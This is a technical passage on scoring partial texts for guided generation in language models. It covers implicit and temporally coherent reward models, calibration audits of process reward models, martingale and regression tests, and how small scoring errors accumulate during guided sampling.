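Rashid and colleagues also argue that a score shouldn't depend on the base generator, because that is the model one is trying to improve. This is right for someone who wants only the single best answer, but wrong for someone who wants to reweight the base generator's texts, as in the basic rule. In that case, the correct weight for a token is an average over what the base generator would write next.

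Their experiments compared the average reward of answers from several methods, as measured by a separate reward model:

| Source of the prefix score | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| None (base generator) | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| Ordinary reward model, at every token | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| Ordinary reward model, on complete segments | 1.73 | 1.92 |
| Preferences between prefixes | 1.56 | 1.63 |
| Average reward of rollouts | 1.15 | 1.24 |
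| Best completion (FaRMA) | 2.05 | 1.80 |

The scorer trained on rollouts, which comes closest to a forecast, did worst of the guided methods. This is some evidence against forecasts, although FaRMA differed in design and training data as well as in its target. The samples were small (100 summaries and 50 dialogues), with standard errors between 0.12 and 0.19. FaRMA's lead over prefix preferences is convincing only on summaries.

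Scoring complete segments gave the highest reward on dialogue but made the responses less varied. Ten responses to the same prompt overlapped by 0.86 on average, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.29 for the base generator.

### Scores from the ratio of two language models

Another remedy gets the prefix score from two language models, a reference model and a copy of it tuned on finished answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, define the score of a text as

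score = β × ln(tuned model's probability ÷ reference model's probability),

where β is a fixed number, 0.05 in their experiments. Developers can tune the copy by applying the Bradley-Terry loss to these scores, a common method known as direct preference optimization (DPO). With right-or-wrong labels, they can apply log loss to σ(score) instead. Both models also assign probabilities to unfinished text, so the same formula scores every prefix without any labels for steps. Researchers call these *implicit* scores.

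The ratio inside the logarithm satisfies the martingale condition automatically. Write R(h) for the ratio at prefix h, P(x | h) for the reference model's probability of the next token x, and T(x | h) for the tuned model's. Adding x multiplies the ratio by T(x | h) ÷ P(x | h). Averaged over the reference model's next tokens, the new ratio is

sum of P(x | h) × R(h) × T(x | h) ÷ P(x | h) = R(h) × sum of T(x | h) = R(h).

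The reference probabilities cancel, and the tuned model's probabilities add up to 1. The step ratio is therefore exactly 1 at every prefix, provided the reference model assigns nonzero probability to every token the tuned model might write.

Suppose the reference model is the toy generator, and tuning changes the probabilities of A and B from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2. The ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, which are the exact values multiplied by 2, and they average 1. If bad tuning gives 0.3 and 0.7 instead, the ratios are 0.6 and 1.4, which also average 1 but rank A and B in the wrong order. The average would be 1 even if the model were tuned on unrelated text, so it doesn't show whether the ratios are good value estimates.

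The condition holds here regardless of the judge, because any language model's probabilities add up to 1. To be accurate, the ratio must also be proportional to the right tilt on finished texts, and only good training can achieve that. If the base generator is the reference model, multiplying its probabilities by the new ratio and renormalising gives exactly the tuned model's probabilities, so guidance by this ratio is just a slower way to sample from the tuned model.

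But developers normally use the logarithm, which doesn't satisfy the condition. In the toy case, ln 1.6 is 0.47 and ln 0.4 is −0.92, so the average falls from 0 to −0.22 after one token. Under the reference model, the logarithm's average falls wherever the two models differ.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the score of a prefix is

β × ln(average of exp(final score ÷ β)),

taken over the reference model's completions. They call this the expected outcome reward, but it is an exponential average, which gives extra weight to the best endings. It approaches the ordinary average when β is very large and the score of the best ending when β is near 0. If a pass scored 1 and a fail 0, then with β = 0.05 the exponential average would be 0.99 after A and 0.92 after B. The large difference between the two prefixes is still there, since dividing by β and exponentiating recovers the ratio of 4 to 1, but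 the raw scores hide it.

The scores also don't measure how hard a prompt is, because they always start at 0. *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for an ideally tuned model, the logarithm of the ratio equals this kind of exponential value minus a constant for the prompt. The fixed start conflicts with right-or-wrong labels. Even if the reference model always answers a prompt correctly, the average score of its answers can't exceed 0, which corresponds to a 50% chance under the log loss.

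### Supervising the ratio at every prefix

Yuan and colleagues' scorer was better at choosing among finished maths solutions than one trained on step labels from rollouts, and it used less than 1/38 of the training data. Scoring partial answers is harder. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that training constrains only the total score for a finished answer, while developers then use the contribution of each token.

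A passing text that begins with A should have a total ratio of 2, which is 1.6 for the first token times 1.25 for the rest. If the training data contain only a few of the many possible endings, the tuned model can reach the same total as 1 × 2 or 0.5 × 4 by making those endings more likely and others less likely. The martingale condition doesn't prevent this, because it would determine the split between tokens only if the totals were right for every possible text, including those that never appeared in training.

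Gao and colleagues' Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model keeps the two language models but trains on every prefix. It divides the score by the number of tokens so far, converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and uses the final verdict as the label. A margin in the loss pushes scores for prefixes of passing and failing texts further apart.

The paper describes the result as a score for telling good prefixes from bad ones rather than a strictly calibrated probability, which follows from the design. With a margin of 1, the score that minimises the loss is 0.90 for a prefix with an 80% pass rate and 0.10 for one with a 20% pass rate. The training data also contain equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, as Maystre and colleagues' maths data do.

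The change helped most in finding the first mistake in a solution. On ProcessBench, the average F1 score rose from 25.4 to 39.1 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and from 42.2 to 45.6 for one with 8 billion. In choosing among finished solutions, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 25.1% to 28.1%, but the larger one's barely changed, from 46.7% to 46.8%. With the smaller model, giving more weight to early prefixes improved the detection of mistakes but made the choice among finished solutions worse, and giving more weight to late prefixes had the opposite effects.

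Predicting the effect of a single token remained difficult. Gao and colleagues took 2,500 possible next tokens, finished the text once from each and compared the outcome with the change in score from adding the token. The correlation was 0.02, about what chance alone would produce in a sample of this size. Even exact values would give a correlation of only about 0.06 if one token typically changes the value by 0.03 and the outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5.

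The scores still helped in reinforcement learning. For the larger model, training on verdicts alone gave an average accuracy of 33.5% on five maths tests. Adding the prefix scores raised it to 36.3%. Using those scores to also update likely tokens that the generator hadn't chosen raised it further, to 37.7%.

### Making an ordinary reward model predict its own final score

Nikulkov's Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling keeps the ordinary reward model and its Bradley-Terry loss on finished answers, then adds two penalties for the scores of prefixes:

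lookahead penalty = sum of (score of the prefix − final score)²

smoothness penalty = sum of (score of the prefix − score of the next prefix)².

The main experiments used weights of 0.01 and 0.1 for the two penalties. The lookahead penalty is direct training with the model's own final score as the target instead of a verdict, and the smoothness penalty is temporal-difference training.

As with TC-λ, the program must treat the later score in both penalties as a fixed target. If it adjusted both scores in the smoothness penalty, the best score for a prefix would be halfway between the score before it and the average score after it. In the toy case, with verdicts of 1 and 0 as the final scores, A would get (0.5 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.65 and B (0.5 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.35. Holding the later score fixed restores 0.8 and 0.2.

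The experimental case for fixed targets is less clear. Nikulkov writes that final accuracy deteriorates faster when the targets can move, but the published figures, as labelled, show the opposite. At a lookahead weight of 0.1, final accuracy was 88.3% with fixed targets and 90.8% with moving ones. At the weight used in the main experiments, the two were within 0.1 percentage points of each other.

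Even a perfect score of this kind wouldn't suit every rule for guided generation. It is the average of the final score, while a tilt of exp(final score) requires the average of the exponential. If passing texts score 1 and failing ones −1, the average scores are 0.6 after A and −0.6 after B. Exponentiating these averages makes 77% of texts begin with A, but the exact figure for this tilt is 73%.

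Nikulkov trained four kinds of reward model on the same preference data, starting from Llama 3.1 8B, and measured how often each picked the better of two answers:

| Training method | Half of each answer | Whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 51.1% | 92.6% |
| Implicit scores (DPO) | 79.8% | 84.4% |
| Bradley-Terry with TC-λ | 71.7% | 92.3% |
| Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling | 84.7% | 92.5% |

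The new method ranked half-finished answers much more accurately with almost no loss of accuracy on whole answers, where the implicit method lost about eight points. When each penalty was used alone at its usual weight, accuracy on half-finished answers was 77.9% with the lookahead penalty and 61.1% with the smoothness penalty, so predicting the final score seems to matter more than smoothness.

The advantage depended on model size. On half-answers, the implicit method scored 73.6% against the new method's 63.5% with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and 75.3% against 57.6% with the 1.7-billion-parameter model. With 32 billion parameters, the new method scored 88.9% and the implicit method 78.3%. These figures all measure ranking. When Nikulkov tested whether the scores behave as conditional expectations, they did so only approximately.

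In one example, a model asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers answers "0,1,1,2,3,5,10,13,21,34", with 10 in place of 8. The ordinary reward model's score fluctuates throughout. The new reward model's score falls sharply at the 10, then partly recovers because the later numbers are correct.

For ProcessBench, Nikulkov trained a version on maths solutions labelled only by their final answers. Its average F1 score was 44.9, compared with 43.2 for the best implicit scorer and 78.3 for the best model trained on step labels. Size explains little of the gap between Nikulkov's model and the step-trained one, since a seven-billion-parameter model from the same family as the latter scored 73.5. A version trained on general preference data instead of maths scored only 23.7.

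*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "process reward model" both for scorers that judge steps and for scorers that forecast the final answer. ProcessBench tests the judgment of steps, which explains some of the gap. So neither the low score of 44.9 nor the small lead over implicit scores is good evidence of how well the scorers forecast.

The method can also reduce memory use and training time in reinforcement learning. PPO, a standard algorithm, normally trains a value model separate from the reward model. Using one unchanged model for both jobs cut peak memory from 75.1 to 54.8 gigabytes and the time per training step from 66.4 to 54.1 seconds. Scores from a separate reward model were comparable.

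Nikulkov also had Gemini 3 Pro compare answers from language models trained with the new method and with ordinary training. It chose the new method's answers 33.7% of the time and the ordinary ones 34.3%, and the rest were ties or inconsistent judgments. But this comparison used a variant that adds a small trainable component to estimate values, which saves as much memory as the main version but no time. The experiments also calculated each token's credit as the final reward minus the current score, and inaccurate scores don't bias that calculation. The similar quality of the answers therefore shows that the scores were good enough for training, but doesn't show that they were accurate forecasts.

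## Testing a prefix score against finished outputs

A score can rank drafts well or speed up training without being an accurate forecast. To check its accuracy, a developer has to complete a sample of drafts and compare the final judgments with the scores. The same completions are enough for four tests, each of which can catch faults the others miss.

### Collecting the completions

The texts should come from the generator whose results the score is meant to forecast, with the same sampling settings, because a prefix's value depends on both. The developer cuts each text at several points, then has the generator finish each prefix a few times and the judge evaluate every completion. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) audited process reward models this way in *Know What You Don't Know*. For each maths problem, a language model wrote eight solutions and then finished every prefix of each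 solution eight times.

The cuts should come after a fixed number of tokens or steps, not at a fraction of the text's final length, because the final length depends on what comes after the cut. Suppose half the texts stop at token 100 and pass, the other half run to token 200 and fail, and nothing before token 100 shows which will happen. Halfway through, the short texts are at token 50 and have an exact value of 0.5. The long ones are at token 100 and haven't stopped, so their value is 0. The average value is 0.25 although half the texts pass, so a perfect scorer would appear to underestimate the pass rate by half.

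Sixty problems can yield thousands of prefixes, but prefixes from the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so the developer should estimate a result's uncertainty by resampling whole problems instead of single prefixes. A fixed number of completions also usually gives a more precise result when spread over many problems, with few rollouts per prefix.

### Comparing scores with pass rates

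A reliability table groups prefixes with similar scores and shows how often each group passes. In the toy case, the scorer that gives 0.9 after A and 0.6 after B would produce this table from 1,000 one-token prefixes:

| Score | Prefixes | Pass rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 500 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average size of the gap, weighted by the number of prefixes in each group. Here it is 0.25. Because a constant score equal to the overall pass rate has an ECE of 0, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compares methods by Brier score and log loss instead.

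Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a group. If scores of 0.6 are too high early in a text and too low later on, a table that pools all lengths may show no gap, so each length needs its own table. Small groups, however, can show gaps by chance alone. Exact scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would still have an ECE of about 0.03 with ten groups of 100 independent verdicts each.

### Correcting for rollout noise

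The pass rate measured from a few rollouts is an estimate. If the true rate is 0.5, the rate measured from eight rollouts has a standard deviation of √(0.25 ÷ 8), or about 0.18. A correct score of 0.5 would then have an average squared error of 0.25 ÷ 8, or about 0.031, when measured against that rate, all of it from sampling error in the rollouts.

The developer can remove this inflation on average. If r is the measured rate and n the number of rollouts, then

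corrected squared error = (score − r)² − r(1 − r) ÷ (n − 1).

The divisor is n − 1 because r(1 − r) is, on average, slightly smaller than p(1 − p), where p is the true rate. The expected value of r(1 − r) is p(1 − p) × (n − 1) ÷ n, so dividing by n − 1 gives an expected value of p(1 − p) ÷ n, which is the variance of the measured rate.

Suppose a prefix has a score of 0.5 and five of its eight rollouts pass. The squared error is 0.125² = 0.016. Subtracting the correction, 0.625 × 0.375 ÷ 7 = 0.033, gives a corrected error of −0.018. Negative values are harmless in an average, and replacing them with 0 would bring back the bias. The correction needs at least two rollouts per prefix.

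Papers use "Brier score" for errors measured against either single verdicts or pass rates. After the first token of the toy case, exact scores have an error of 0.16 against single verdicts, 0.02 against pass rates from eight rollouts, and 0 after the correction. Park and colleagues compare scores with pass rates, so their figures are much lower than a comparison with single verdicts would give.

### Comparing a prefix with its next steps

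The branch test checks the martingale condition directly. From each prefix, the developer samples several next steps, scores the longer prefixes, and compares the average of their scores with the original prefix's score. The rollouts already contain these next steps, so the test needs only extra scoring. If a step finishes the text, the developer uses the final verdict instead of a score.

Sampling adds noise here too. From the empty prefix of the toy case, exact next scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, so the average of eight has a standard deviation of 0.11. A gap of 0.1 at one prefix therefore means little. A developer can correct the squared gap by subtracting the sample variance of the next scores divided by the number of scores. When the steps are single tokens, a developer can avoid the noise by scoring every likely token and weighting the scores by the base probabilities.

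Gaps at different prefixes can cancel out when averaged, as they do for the filler-token scorer, so the developer should square them first. Squaring makes that scorer's problem visible, because its average squared gap after the first token is 0.09.

For guided generation, the step ratio is more informative than the gap because the basic rule multiplies by scores. When a score rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the gap is only 0.01, but the step ratio is 2. The branch test can't replace the reliability table, because scores of 0.3 after A and 0.7 after B are badly wrong but would still pass the test at the first token.

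### Looking for predictable errors and revisions

Another test uses linear regression to look for patterns in the remaining error, which is the verdict minus the current score. If the scores are calibrated, the error averages zero at every score, so a line fitted to the errors is flat. For one-token prefixes in the toy case, several scorers would give these results:

| Scores for A and B | Average errors | Slope | Fault |
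|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 and 0 | 0 | None |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.5 | Too close together |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | −0.1 and 0.1 | −0.25 | Too far apart |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | −0.1 and −0.4 | 1 | Too close together, and too high |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.5 and −0.5 | −2.5 | In the wrong order |

A positive slope means that the scores are too close to their average, and a negative slope means that they are too far from it. At a slope of −1, the pass rate doesn't depend on the score, and below −1, higher scores go with lower pass rates.

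The developer can run the same regression on each revision, which is the next score minus the current one. If the slope is positive, high scores tend to rise further and low scores tend to fall further, because the current scores are too close to the middle or the later ones are too extreme. If the slope is negative, scores tend to move back towards the middle, because the current scores are too extreme or the later ones have lost information.

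Together, the two regressions can show which score to fix. For the filler-token scorer, the slope is −1 for the revisions after the first token but 0 for the errors. The first score is calibrated, so the score after the filler needs fixing.

A score can be inconsistent even when the line is flat. If it rose by 0.1 at every step, the slope would be 0, so the average revision needs checking as well. Information other than the current score may also predict the error. After the filler, every score is 0.5, so no line can be fitted, but the previous revision still predicts the error: texts whose score fell by 0.3 pass 80% of the time. The economist William Nordhaus proposed tests of this kind in 1987 to check whether people's past revisions to a forecast of an event predict their later revisions or the final error.

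### Measuring total movement

The remaining test uses Augenblick and Rabin's identity. If the score starts at p, its squared changes from the start of the text to the verdict should add up to p(1 − p) on average. A higher average suggests overreaction, forgetting or noise, and a lower one suggests that the score responds too weakly.

With many prompts, the developer should calculate p(1 − p) for each prompt and then average the results. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 0.9 and half have 0.1, the correct total is 0.09. Using the overall pass rate of 0.5 would give 0.25 and hide a large excess.

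Breaking the total down by step shows where an excess arises. At each step, the average squared change in the score s should equal the average fall in s(1 − s). The filler-token scorer has a total of 0.43 instead of 0.25. Its two averages match at the first token, where both are 0.09, and at the verdict, where both are 0.25. At the filler, the squared change is 0.09 but s(1 − s) rises by 0.09, from 0.16 to 0.25, so the whole excess of 0.18 comes from that step.

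This test is very sensitive to small random errors at every token. Suppose each score in a 1,000-token text has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. These errors add only 0.0001 to the average squared error of the scores, too little to show up in a reliability table. But each change from one score to the next includes the errors of both scores, so the total movement grows by 1,000 × 0.0002 = 0.2, which almost doubles it in the toy case.

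Figures published by Nikulkov allow a rough version of the test for reward models. If scores are consistent, the expected squared distance to the final score equals the expected sum of the remaining squared changes. For the ordinary reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, the average squared change per token was 9.18, and the average squared distance to the final score was 13.62. If the changes were spread evenly over the response, consistent scores would produce these figures only for responses about 4 tokens long. For the Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling version, the figures were 0.06 and 1.22, which would fit responses of about 40 tokens. Training allowed up to 1,024 tokens, and most written answers are longer than 40, so even the improved scores probably change more than consistent scores would.

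### The mistake of sorting by outcome

Checking a scorer separately on texts that pass and texts that fail makes even exact scores look biased. In the toy case, 500 of 1,000 texts pass. Of those 500, 400 begin with A and scored 0.8 after the first token, and 100 begin with B and scored 0.2. Their average score was 0.68, so the scorer seems to have underestimated them by 0.32. The texts that fail averaged 0.32, so it seems to have overestimated them by the same amount.

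These scores are sound. Some of the texts passed by luck, and a scorer could give every passing text a 1 only if it had access to the verdicts in advance. Grouping is safe when it uses only information available at the time of scoring, such as the topic of the prompt or the number of tokens so far.

Sorting by outcome also distorts the regression. Among passing texts, the remaining error is 0.2 after A and 0.8 after B. Among failing texts, it is −0.8 after A and −0.2 after B. In both groups the error falls as the score rises, with a slope of −1, but the slope is 0 when the groups are combined.

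An appendix to Nikulkov's paper has this problem. To test whether each score is the expected value of the final score, Nikulkov measured the average gap between the two, the squared error, and the correlation between the remaining error and the current score. Nikulkov made each measurement separately for the responses people preferred and those they rejected. Early in the text, the scores were too low for preferred responses and too high for rejected ones, and both gaps shrank as the text went on. The pattern is intuitive, as Nikulkov says, but scores that exactly equaled the expected final score would produce it too, so we can't tell from it whether the scores are biased.

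The positive correlation between the remaining error and the current score is more informative. Separating preferred responses from rejected ones would normally make this correlation negative for exact scores, as in the toy case, because preferred responses tend to have high final scores. The split therefore probably doesn't explain the positive correlation, which may be even stronger in the combined data. Most likely, the scores are too close to the middle of the range. Nikulkov concludes that the model doesn't fully use the information in the text. Some of the unused information is already in the score, since moving high scores up and low scores down would reduce the error.

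The appendix also groups scores by their position as a percentage of the response's final length, which can create apparent bias in the way described above. Combining the preferred and rejected responses and grouping scores by number of tokens would avoid both problems. The test would still compare the scores only with the model's own final score, not with a person's verdict.

### What audits of process reward models have found

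Park and colleagues audited three process reward models on solutions by six generators. The problems came from MATH and from the much harder 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The table shows results for one of the reward models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, before and after they recalibrated it on 500 MATH training problems.

| Problems and generator | Brier score | ECE |
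|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.241, then 0.069 | 0.279, then 0.094 |
| MATH, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.101, then 0.082 | 0.098, then 0.086 |
| MATH, R1-Qwen-7B | 0.148, then 0.083 | 0.110, then 0.086 |
| AIME, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.289, then 0.072 | 0.355, then 0.098 |
| AIME, R1-Qwen-7B | 0.414, then 0.069 | 0.508, then 0.069 |

Before recalibration, the scorer's estimates were much too high, especially for weak generators and hard problems. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, overestimates accounted for 0.402 of the total error of 0.414.

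Part of the reason is that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues built this scorer to judge steps rather than forecast outcomes, so a correct first step should score high even if the generator will almost certainly get the problem wrong. The scorer also has no information about which generator will finish the solution, so it gives a draft the same score whether the generator is weak or strong.

Most of the drop in Brier score on AIME, from 0.414 to 0.069, could come from lowering every score, without separating good drafts from bad ones any better. R1-Qwen-7B solves about 14% of these problems in one attempt. If its prefixes also succeed 14% of the time on average, a constant score of 0.14 would have a Brier score of at most 0.12.

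Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, divide a scorer's error into two parts:

score − target generator's pass rate = (score − training generator's pass rate) + (training generator's pass rate − target generator's pass rate).

Suppose a prefix has a score of 0.8, the generator that produced the training labels finishes it correctly 80% of the time, and the target generator does so 50% of the time. The score is exactly right for the first generator, so the whole error of 0.3 comes from the change of generator, and more labels from the first generator wouldn't reduce it. A developer can measure both the scorer's training error and the error from changing generators by finishing the same prefixes with each generator.

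In their experiments on maths problems with images, the errors were centred on zero when the problems were familiar and the generator was the one used in training. The errors were much larger on a set of geometry problems left out of the training data. When a weaker model with two billion parameters finished the solutions, the scores were too high on average, especially on unfamiliar problems.

### Recalibrating the scores

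The simplest repair is to correct each score with a curve fitted to measured pass rates. *Temperature scaling* divides the scorer's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. *Histogram binning* groups prefixes with similar scores and replaces each score with its group's pass rate. *Isotonic regression* fits a curve that never decreases as the original score rises. All three methods give prefixes with the same original score the same corrected score.

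Park and colleagues found that such methods often help with weak generators, whose scores are almost all too high. But the methods usually fail when a curve fitted on MATH is applied to AIME. If a score of 0.9 means an 80% chance of success on MATH and a 20% chance on AIME, no single curve can be right for both. Simple methods can work better for judging text that already exists. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a two-parameter correction fitted only on MATH also worked in other domains, except code.

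Their own method fine-tunes a small part of the scorer for each generator, so the correction can depend on the problem and the steps so far. It uses *quantile regression*, which predicts chosen points in the range of plausible pass rates. For the 10% point, the loss for an overestimate is nine times the loss for an underestimate of the same size. About 90% of the measured rates should therefore lie above the prediction, which makes it a cautious estimate for setting a sampling budget. The method also predicts the 50% point, or median, which is the score used for the results in the table.

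The median is the wrong target for guided generation for the same reason that absolute error is the wrong loss. If the scorer can't distinguish between ten prefixes, of which six always fail and four always pass, their median pass rate is 0, so the basic rule would exclude all ten even though their mean pass rate is 0.4.

In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) predict the whole distribution of plausible pass rates instead of a few percentiles. They use *optimal transport*, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another, to learn a curve for each prefix that gives the pass rate at any percentile. The curve can't decrease, whereas percentiles predicted separately are sometimes out of order, with the 60th lower than the 50th. Averaging the curve gives the mean pass rate needed for guided generation.

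They tested both approaches on the three scorers that Park and colleagues used. The table shows the average change in the Brier score on AIME after training on MATH problems, where a negative number is an improvement.

| Scorer | Optimal transport | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | −65.9% | −46.9% |
| ReasonEval-7B | −43.8% | −36.3% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | +52.2% | +62.4% |

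The last row shows that recalibration can make a scorer's estimates worse. The Shepherd scorer, which was trained on automated labels, was already much closer to a forecast than the Qwen scorer. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, its Brier score was 0.172, compared with 0.716 for the Qwen scorer. Recalibration raised Shepherd's score to 0.466 with optimal transport and to 0.310 with quantile regression. A correction learned on one set of problems therefore needs to be audited on the problems where the developer will use it.

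The percentages make the comparison between the two methods look clearer than it is. Ma and colleagues used the mean as the score for optimal transport and the median for quantile regression, and squared error favours the mean. For quantile regression, they also trained only a linear layer on top of the scorer, not part of the scorer itself. The absolute figures differ between the two papers too. For the same case and the same collection of prefixes, Park and colleagues report an uncorrected Brier score of 0.414, while Ma and colleagues report 0.716. The results are therefore best compared within each paper.

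### Predicting how far to trust a score

A further problem with predicted ranges is that rollout noise widens them. Suppose a prefix's true pass rate is known to be 0.5. With eight rollouts, the 10th percentile of the measured rates is 0.25, so quantile regression would set the lower limit at 0.25. The range would reflect the small number of rollouts instead of any uncertainty about the true pass rate.

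Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Their scorer, BetaPRM, predicts a mean pass rate and a *concentration*, which describes how sure it is of that mean. Together they define a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with

standard deviation = √(mean × (1 − mean) ÷ (concentration + 1)).

With a mean of 0.5, a concentration of 3 gives a standard deviation of 0.25, and a concentration of 24 gives 0.1. Training maximises the probability of the observed count, such as 11 passes in 16 rollouts. This probability already accounts for chance variation in the rollouts, so the concentration needs to describe only uncertainty about the true pass rate.

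A second term in the loss weakens this separation. It multiplies the concentration by the gap between the predicted mean and the measured rate, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. With 16 rollouts and a true rate of 0.5, the gap averages about 0.1 even when the prediction is perfect. The term therefore also discourages justified confidence, most strongly for rates near 0.5. Still, removing it lowered average accuracy on four benchmarks by about one point.

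When choosing the best of 16 solutions, BetaPRM was on average 1.3 to 3.4 points more accurate than a model trained the ordinary way on the same data, depending on the underlying model. The selection rule subtracts a penalty for uncertain steps, so the gain shows that the concentration carries useful information, but not that it is the right size. To check its size, a developer could collect prefixes with a predicted mean of 0.5 and a predicted standard deviation of 0.1. If the concentration is right, the variance of their measured pass rates should be 0.01 after subtracting rollout noise.

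### Beliefs stated during reasoning

A developer might also estimate a language model's chance of being right from its own reasoning, and use that estimate as a prefix score. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied the revision regression to beliefs expressed in model reasoning. Six models reasoned about forecasting questions, online forum debates and whether to accept scientific papers. Another model, GPT-4o, rated the belief expressed at each step on a scale from 0 to 1. The Martingale Score is the slope when revisions are regressed on the earlier belief.

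The slope was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups in which a model reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on forum debates. These averages are for a single step, and the effect can accumulate over several. If the slope stayed at 0.037 for ten steps, a belief would end up about 44% further from the balance point, which is the belief at which the expected revision is zero.

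He and colleagues interpret a positive slope as *entrenchment*, a tendency to move further toward an existing opinion regardless of the evidence. The slope alone doesn't establish this, since it would also be positive if the early beliefs were not extreme enough and the later ones were correct. As evidence against that explanation, they report that set-ups with slopes further from zero had worse Brier scores on forecasting questions. They didn't establish the same link for decisions on papers, possibly because acceptance is a noisy measure of quality.

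Errors in GPT-4o's ratings are unlikely to have created the positive slopes. If a rating of the earlier belief is too high by chance, the revision that follows looks too low by the same amount. Independent errors would therefore lower the slope and make entrenchment harder to detect. Errors shared across ratings could still raise it, for example if GPT-4o mistook more emphatic writing for stronger belief. Its ratings correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human evaluators.

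Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, studied a model that answers the same multiple-choice question many times in a row and can see its previous answers. The average probability of each option drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The early drift violates the martingale condition, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the later stability doesn't establish that the condition holds. The filler-token scorer, for example, averages 0.5 at every step, even though each individual change at the filler is completely predictable.

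## How inconsistent scores distort guided generation

A branch test might find step ratios of 1.01 at prefixes where they should be 1. An error that small is harmless over a short text, but guided generation uses new scores at every token, so the effect on a long text depends on how hundreds of these ratios combine.

### What the step ratios do to a finished text

The sum that the basic rule divides by is the average next score, which equals the current score times the step ratio. Therefore

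guided probability of a token = base probability × new score ÷ (current score × step ratio).

Multiply this along a complete text and the intermediate scores cancel, as they did for exact values, but the step ratios remain:

guided probability of the text = base probability × (final score ÷ starting score) ÷ product of the step ratios.

If every ratio is 1, the guided generator reweights the base generator's texts exactly by their final scores. If the ratios along one text multiply to 2, the guided generator produces that text half as often as it would under exact reweighting.

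When a ratio is above 1, the rule has chosen that prefix too rarely. The scores one token later are higher, but they raise all the continuations together, so dividing by the sum removes the increase. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) uses the same ratio in its particle methods, as the weight that corrects a partial text for the basic rule's last choice.

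The filler-token version of the toy case shows what the product does. The text begins with A or B, the filler follows, and one more token decides the verdict, which is the final score. All four scorers below start at 0.5 and every guided text passes, but the mix of texts differs from scorer to scorer.

| Scorer | Scores after A, then after the filler | Scores after B, then after the filler | Product of ratios for A | Product of ratios for B | Texts that begin with A |
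|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Forgets at the filler | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Too high | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 60% |
| One token late | 0.5, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 50% |

The forgetful scorer violates the martingale condition badly, with ratios of 0.625 and then 1.6 after A. But it loses information where the generator has no choice of token, and because the ratios multiply to 1, the error has cancelled by the next choice. The late scorer gets the same information one token too late, so it gives no guidance about the first token.

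### Which errors add up and which cancel

Two passing texts of 500 tokens with the same base probability should be equally common. But if the step ratio is exactly 1 throughout the first text and 1.01 throughout the second, the second text is rarer by a factor of 1.01^500, or about 145.

Errors in random directions distort generation much less. If each ratio is independently 1% too high or too low, the logarithm of the product of the 500 ratios has a standard deviation of about 0.01 × √500 = 0.22, so a typical text is off by a factor of about 1.25. Large distortions come from errors that go in the same direction throughout one kind of text, as when a scorer rates every step of an unfamiliar method of proof slightly too low.

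Errors that affect all texts equally cancel. Zhao and colleagues prove that the exact scores are fixed only up to a constant for each position in the text. If a scorer doubled every score at the tenth token, the guided generator would produce the same texts, because all the candidates for that token would gain equally.

This stops working when texts can end at different lengths. Suppose scores for unfinished texts grow by an extra 1% with each token, while a finished text gets its true verdict. After 200 tokens, the unfinished texts score 7.3 times too high, so the rule gives continuing 7.3 times too much weight relative to ending the text. A reward model that gives longer drafts higher scores could therefore make guided answers too long even if it ranks drafts of equal length perfectly.

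A developer who scores every candidate token already has the sum needed for the step ratio, and can record the ratios without extra computation. For texts of the same length written from the same prompt, a wide spread in the products of these ratios means that guidance has favoured some texts for reasons unrelated to their final scores, whatever the average product is.

### A 10% error over 400 steps

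Rohatgi and colleagues use their three-letter generator, whose texts pass only if they contain no *c*, to show that a small scoring error can distort guided generation. With exact values, guided generation would write *a* and *b* equally often. In their example, the scorer is exact except that its scores are 10% too high whenever the latest letter is *a*.

At each position, *a* has a weight of 1.1 and *b* a weight of 1, so the guided generator writes *a* with probability 1.1 ÷ 2.1 = 0.524. Over 400 letters, the expected number of *a*'s is 209.5 instead of 200. With correct scores, this number would have a standard deviation of 10, so the error shifts the distribution by almost one standard deviation.

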